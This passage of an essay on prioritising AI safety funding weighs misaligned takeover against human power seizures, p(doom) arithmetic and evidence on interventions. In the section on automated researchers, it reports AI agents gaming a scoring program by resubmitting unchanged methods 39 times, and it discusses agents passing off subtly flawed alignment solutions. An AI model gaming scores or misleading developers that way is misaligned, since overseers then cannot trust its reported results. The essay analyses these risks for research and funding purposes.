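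That seems the right place to locate the dispute, but it leaves out Dai's claim that work that looks useful can do harm. That claim goes beyond replaceability, which at worst makes a researcher's contribution zero.

Dai's alternative may not be very tractable either. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he listed the problems he had spent years trying to explain, and said he felt some hopelessness about making all of them legible to the relevant people, even with the greatest plausible effort. He saw some hope in the possibility that future AI advisers might understand them better. If explaining an obscure problem has only a small chance of success, ordinary work on a legible one could still be worth more, provided that it doesn't bring release much closer.

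### Human seizures of power

The argument about neglect takes a different form when people compare misaligned AI with humans who use AI to seize power. *New 80k problem profile* describes the second danger as AI letting a small group amass huge, unchecked power over everyone else. If machines do most of the work, rulers and companies no longer need many people to cooperate with them. A small group could get its way with a large workforce of AI systems, and a single developer might gain an enormous lead over the rest of the world.

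The share of the risk that comes from a permanent human dictatorship depends first on how we define a catastrophe, although the definition doesn't change the danger itself. If only mass death and AI systems taking control count, the dictatorship's share is zero. Clarke and colleagues used a broader definition, which also counts cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A permanent dictatorship could easily meet that definition.

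People who want more work on the problem usually point to how few people are doing it. A LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration* says that far too few people work on it, and that they are mostly at three organisations: Formation Research, EuroSafeAI (the author's own group) and Forethought, which studies large strategic questions.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that misaligned AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that a small group of people seizes power. The second danger then contributes 12 percentage points of risk (20% of the remaining 60%), less than a quarter of the total. Suppose also that work on misalignment receives between 10 and 100 times as much money and labour as work on preventing human seizures of power. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next dollar does between 3 and 30 times as much good if it is spent on preventing human seizures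 of power rather than on misalignment.

The argument that work on the power problem is highly valuable because few people do it assumes that the problem is as tractable as misalignment. If misalignment gets ten times the resources, the advantage of working on the power problem disappears when doubling resources would solve only a third as much of that problem as of misalignment. If misalignment gets a hundred times the resources, the advantage disappears at a thirtieth. The assumption of logarithmic returns is also least reliable in a very young field, where the first few people may spend years finding out what there is to do.

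80,000 Hours' career guide *Extreme power concentration* separates how pressing a problem is from who should work on it. It ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and says that much more effort seems warranted. Yet it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly, because the field is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. For people who are well placed to help, it says that working on the problem is pretty likely to be the best option.

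80,000 Hours also suggests that solutions might not last, because people in authority who want more power may be able to remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Safeguards against misuse by terrorists are less vulnerable to this, since terrorists rarely have the authority to remove them.

The best objection to weighing the two dangers separately is that work on one affects the other. According to the LessWrong post, solving alignment would make AI systems reliably do what their operators want, which gives the operators immense power. In the example, suppose alignment research halves the risk of misaligned takeover from 40% to 20%. The danger from people then contributes 16 percentage points to total risk instead of 12, because more worlds survive to face it. Total risk falls from 52% to 36%, a reduction of 16 points instead of 20. If obedient AI systems also raised the chance of a seizure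 of power from 20% to 30%, total risk would be 44%, and the research would have lowered it by only 8 points.

That is still a gain, so the objection doesn't show that alignment research is a mistake. But someone who expects alignment researchers to succeed has more reason to work on human power, whether or not that problem is neglected now.

Some policies could help with both misalignment and power concentration. *AI 2040* proposes that developers publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres. In the interview, Kokotajlo said that this would speed up safety research and let outsiders see what values a company was giving its AI systems. He would require countries to let others catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government had a monopoly. If a funder first divided the money between the two risks, both programmes might reject such a policy,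 because each would count only half of its benefit.

### How exactly anyone needs to know the probability of doom

People in AI safety often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. One common argument is that the precise number hardly matters for choosing what to do, because any risk above about 1% already makes AI one of the largest existential dangers. The next step is then to find out how much a project would change that risk.

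The argument holds for projects that work on the same risk. If one project removes 2% of the risk and another removes 3%, the second is 1.5 times as effective, whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

Arguing from risk shares also works surprisingly well when we compare AI with something else. Suppose that an alignment project lowers the odds of a catastrophe by a tenth, whatever they were.

| Probability of catastrophe before the project | Fall in risk (points) |
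|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

Two people who put the risk at 20% and 80% should value this project nearly equally. Someone who puts it at 1% would value it about a sixteenth as much. The project's value therefore depends on the order of magnitude of the risk, and on whether the bad outcome is very likely or almost certain. Most arguments about whether the risk is 30% or 50% would not change a grant.

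The exact number matters more when a policy does serious harm of its own. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of AI takeover but lock in bad rules that do as much harm as one extra percentage point of risk. It is worth passing only if takeover risk is above 10%. People who put the risk at 20% and 45% would both support the law, and someone at 5% would oppose it. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* interprets the disagreement with Ball in this way: if the chance of takeover is about 50%, the danger of doing nothing far outweighs the danger of locking in bad rules. But an estimate of p(doom) couldn't settle the argument alone. If the bad rules did as much harm as five percentage points of risk, the law would be worth passing only above 50%, and Greenblatt's 45% would count against it.

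## What is known about the effects of AI safety interventions

That example assumes the law removes a tenth of the takeover risk. A legislator or funder with a real proposal has to estimate the figure, and a wild guess would be little better than a risk share. Splitting the estimate into steps helps, because some steps have much better evidence than others.

### The steps of an estimate

Consider a research project that looks for a way to detect hidden goals in AI systems. It lowers catastrophe risk only if the researchers find a method that works, companies use it, and using it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If somebody else would have found the same method in time, the project changes nothing. It could even raise the risk, for instance if the method also helps developers build more capable systems sooner. So

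fall in risk = *s* × *a* × *n* × *f* − *h*,

where *s* is the chance that the research succeeds, *a* is the chance that companies then adopt the method, *n* is the chance that nobody else would have supplied it in time, *f* is the fall in total risk if companies adopt it, and *h* is the risk that side effects add. Dividing the result by the cost gives the fall in risk per dollar.

Suppose the project costs $10 million and a funder has settled on the ranges below, which are all invented. The effects are small, so the table gives them in chances in a million (one percentage point is 10,000 in a million). The last two columns show the project's net effect when one step is at its low or high value and the others are at their central values.

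| Step | Low | Central | High | Net fall in risk at the low value | Net fall in risk at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research succeeds (*s*) | 20% | 40% | 80% | 20 | 140 |
| Companies adopt the method (*a*) | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 300 |
| Nobody else would have supplied it (*n*) | 25% | 50% | 100% | 20 | 140 |
| Fall in risk if adopted (*f*) | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | −12 | 780 |
| Risk added by side effects (*h*) | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | −20 |

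At the central values, the project lowers risk by 80 in a million before accounting for side effects and 60 in a million after, so each one-in-a-million reduction in risk costs about $170,000. If the project costs between $5 million and $20 million, that figure ranges from about $80,000 to $330,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the fall in risk if adopted, *f*. Its high value is 100 times its low value, compared with 16 times for adoption and four times each for success, the work of others and cost. If the funder is equally confident in each range and the steps are independent, *f* accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in the logarithm of the benefit per dollar, leaving out side effects, and adoption for about 20%. The variance can be divided this way because the steps multiply, so their logarithms add.

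Even so, the funder shouldn't necessarily spend the most effort on estimating *f*, because nobody knows how to observe it. A few conversations with companies, on the other hand, might narrow the range for adoption considerably.

Side effects matter more for whether the project reduces risk overall than for the size of its effect. If the project speeds up capabilities enough to add 100 in a million to the risk, it does more harm than good even if everything else goes as expected.

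If the three values of *f* are equally likely, their average is 7,400 in a million, and the project's expected effect is 276 in a million, compared with the central estimate of 60. Most of that expected effect comes from the optimistic value, for which the funder probably has very little evidence.

### An economic model with an assumed effect

The same gap appears when economists ask how much a country should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats an AI catastrophe like any other risk of death. US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

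The best level of spending in his model satisfies

(share of GDP spent on reducing risk) / (share spent on consumption) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on it rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the two by 180 gives 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its GDP on reducing AI risk. This estimate counts only people already alive.

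The full model replaces the single figure for effectiveness with two: the fraction of the risk that spending could ever remove, and the share of that fraction that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on reducing the risk. In his main case, Jones sets both at one half and assumes a 1% risk over ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best level falls to 5.9%.

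Because those halves are assumptions rather than estimates, Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the removable fraction from 0 to 1, the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 0.99, and several other quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was low and the way of reducing it was ineffective.

His condition for spending anything at all depends on both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. Roughly, the product of the risk, the removable fraction, the effect of spending a year's GDP, the number of years and the value of life has to exceed 1. In the main case it is about 3, so dividing either the risk or the effectiveness by ten would bring it below 1. A larger risk can make up for less effective spending, but the size of the risk alone isn't enough to tell whether the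 condition holds.

The 8.1% figure is an average across simulations, each of which finds the best spending for a country that knows exactly how well its spending works. That average isn't necessarily the best plan for a country that doesn't know. The model also treats all spending on AI risk as one category, so it doesn't help anyone choose between work on alignment and work on misuse.

### What researchers think $10 million would buy

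O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to the question a funder faces. They listed 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI, and asked researchers to rate the areas they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements, one about importance and one about tractability. The first was that solving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

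The importance question is about something like a removal effect, since its premise is that the whole problem has gone away, while the tractability question is about a marginal change. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings from the two questions to score how promising each area was.

If important areas were always tractable, the second question would be unnecessary. In fact the two ratings have a correlation of only about 0.5 across the 76 areas with enough answers. These four areas show how far they can diverge:

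| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Testing which values a model has | 3.75 | 4.25 | 21 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |

Access control tied for third in importance but ranked near the bottom for tractability. A funder with $10 million who considered only importance would have put it near the top. A funder with much more might be right to do so, because several of the important but intractable areas were kinds of security engineering that probably need larger programmes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated projects of more than $10 million for these areas. The tractability ratings apply to a particular budget and deadline, as marginal estimates should.

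The numbers are unreliable. Only 53 of the 515 invited researchers took part, and each area in the ranking had between 3 and 16 ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and four rated its tractability. If one of those four had given a score two points lower, the area would have dropped from first to fifth. Participants also rated their own fields, which may have inflated the scores.

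No one can convert the products into risk reduction either, because someone who strongly agrees that an area matters doesn't necessarily think it matters five times as much as someone who strongly disagrees. A harm that kills 100 people is also much smaller than the catastrophes that misalignment researchers mostly worry about.

In the free-text answers, one respondent also worried that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help people advance dangerous capabilities as well as predict them. Neither rating would capture this side effect.

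### Forecasts with and without a policy

A direct way to estimate *f* is to ask forecasters for the risk with and without a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the best example. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

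| Situation | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In the bad scenario, the two safeguards together lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points and cancel nearly all of the increase due to AI. A risk share does not measure this reduction. The reduction is larger than the baseline risk of 0.3%, so someone who saw only the baseline would greatly underestimate how much the safeguards could lower the risk.

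The forecast provides only one step of the estimate. If the bad scenario has a 10% chance of happening, the safeguards' expected benefit from that scenario is about 0.085 points. A campaign for them has a smaller expected benefit, because it may fail or governments may act without it. The forecast also covers a package, so it doesn't show how much a screening law would achieve if companies neglected their safeguards. Finally, the difference between two medians may not match the effect that any particular expert expected the safeguards to have.

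Another reason for caution is that the experts underestimated AI progress on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The forecasting evidence on misaligned AI is weaker. At a 2023 workshop, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, tried to identify which policies would most reduce the existential risk from misalignment. Around 20 people took part, but on average only five or six forecast each question. To judge policies on AI hardware, the organisers asked how many developers would be at the frontier in 2030, which is only an indirect measure of the risk of catastrophe. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

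### Counting research instead of risk

Other analysts estimate how much research a programme produces but not how much that research reduces risk, which is the hardest step. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes models, built for the Center for AI Safety, that estimate the benefits of programmes such as a university group, an undergraduate course and research stipends in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year's work by a research scientist, adjusted for the quality and relevance of the work.

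A year of research is a sensible unit for a funder choosing between a course and a stipend. Both work by producing researchers, and if a year of research lowers risk by the same unknown amount whoever does it, that amount cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel when the funder compares either one with a campaign for a law. The models also cover only technical research, so they leave out any benefit from students who go into policy because of a programme.

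*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to set a cost-effectiveness threshold. Sempere, who had earlier proposed Shapley values for sharing credit, rates randomised trials as impossible and Shapley values as "even more impossible". He considers it feasible "with effort" to estimate the direct reduction in risk, but recommends doing so only as a maybe. He does recommend estimating intermediate outputs, such as research years, and checking whether an intervention clears a threshold.

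### Automated researchers and measured failures

Two 2026 experiments measured intermediate outcomes more carefully than a survey can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research with little human help. The experiment covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

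Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small open model, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. Each test score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed, as a fraction. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero however well it did on the others. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

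The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would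 cost about $130, not counting the chips or the human work of building the tests.

In the formula, these results raise *s* and lower the cost for failures that people already know how to measure. They may also lower *n*, because if any company can fix a measurable failure in a weekend, a charity that pays for the same work will seldom change the outcome. A grant to build a test for a failure that has none might still matter.

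The experiment provides little evidence about *f*. Lying less often in tests is only a proxy for not helping to cause a catastrophe, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. When the agents could improve on only one test, their methods didn't generalise, so the choice of tests clearly matters.

Such work can also raise risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated researchers could produce a convincing solution for aligning the next system that has a hidden flaw, leading developers to believe wrongly that they have succeeded. If the researchers found no solution, developers would at least know that they had failed. The danger is greatest for tasks where humans have trouble judging the work, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks.

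Even on easy-to-score tasks, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers didn't report any methods from these attempts, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

### Novices in a laboratory

The other experiment concerns misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help untrained people do the kind of laboratory work that making a virus requires. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks such as growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A random half could use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, while the other half had only the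 internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

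This measures the danger, not a safeguard, but it puts a rough upper limit on what a safeguard could have done. If AI multiplies success by 1.4, a perfect filter that removed all its help would cut success by 29%. The cut would be 62% at the top of the range and zero at the bottom. A policy that blocked only some of the help would do less.

That limit applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, and AI has improved since. Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. A deliberate epidemic would require someone who wants to cause one to obtain the materials, complete the whole process with a dangerous virus and release it.

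To connect laboratory results to the risk of an epidemic, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results and then estimate the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and virologists' predictions were the least accurate. Experts had overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work, though they had underestimated how soon it would pass a written virology test.

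When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them for a forecast on the supposition that a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The median was then 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI made no difference. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore little more than doubled the forecast risk. Someone who assumed that risk rises in proportion to laboratory success would overstate the benefit of a policy that reduced that success.

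### How the options changed during 2026

Feasible interventions can change faster than anyone's estimate of the total risk. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on their alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covers only the same ten kinds of failure, but the scores suggest an AI system could soon do some of the work of aligning its successor.

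In the same year, some companies paused part of their training, some pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them, and several signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Funders who once had to guess whether a company would ever accept such measures now have some examples, though these don't show how much a pause or outside evaluation reduces risk.

In the worked example, suppose the pledges doubled the chance that companies would adopt the new method, from 20% to 40%. The project's net effect would rise from 60 to 140 in a million. But companies that are keen to adopt safety methods are also more likely to develop them. If the chance that nobody else would supply the method fell from 50% to 25%, the net effect would return to 60 in a million. Evidence that companies are keener to adopt safety methods can therefore leave the value of a grant unchanged, or even reduce it.

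The value of a voluntary promise also depends on how likely the company is to keep it when doing so goes against its interests. A grant to help make such promises binding might look better after companies have made them than before, because there are then promises to work with.

### Whether these estimates are any better than shares

One objection is that this approach replaces one guess with several. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to estimates of the risk itself, on which researchers have reached no consensus. Estimates of effects might seem even less reliable, because the fall in risk from a policy is the difference between two of these probabilities and may be much smaller than the error in either.

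Splitting a forecast into steps doesn't always help. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Joe Carlsmith compares his estimates for a chain of events leading to catastrophe with those of forecasters with excellent records. He put the whole chain at 5% and they put it at 1%. On the step in which AI systems disempower humanity, he gave 40% and they gave 5%. The forecasters' figures for the last three steps alone multiply to 0.5%, which is inconsistent with the 1% they gave for the whole chain.

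The objection is right about *f*. The surveys and experiments don't measure it, and the biosecurity forecasts of it come from people who had already been badly wrong about related questions. But when a funder compares two policies that address the same risk, uncertainty about the size of that risk cancels out.

The usual reply is that a funder has to make these guesses, even if they go unstated. In the main example, somebody who picks the alignment programme over the misuse policy at the same price assumes that the policy would remove at most three times as large a fraction of the risk in its pathway as the programme would in its own. Somebody who chooses by risk share makes the same assumption without stating it. A funder who spends nothing also makes a guess, which is that neither option is worth its price. Even the essay on unreliable probabilities accepts that governments must prioritise,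 and notes that they don't worry much about alien invasions.

I think this reply succeeds in showing that every choice depends on some assumption about effects. But it doesn't show that a number with two decimal places is a better assumption than an experienced person's judgement, and a precise-looking number may persuade people who should have been suspicious of it.

Judging whether an effect exceeds a threshold is easier than estimating its size. With the other steps at their central values, the project in the worked example does more good than harm if adoption of the method would lower total risk by more than 0.05 percentage points, or about 0.4% of the 12-point alignment pathway. People who disagree about whether the true figure is 0.2 points or 2 can still agree that it exceeds this threshold. If another grant of the same size would reduce risk by 60 in a million, the threshold for preferring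 this project rises to 0.2 points, and their disagreement may affect the decision.

A funder can correct parts of an effect estimate before any catastrophe happens, unlike a risk share. Two years after making a grant, the funder will know whether the researchers found a method, what it cost, whether companies are using it and whether anyone else found it first. If companies ignored the method, the funder can lower the adoption estimate for the next project.
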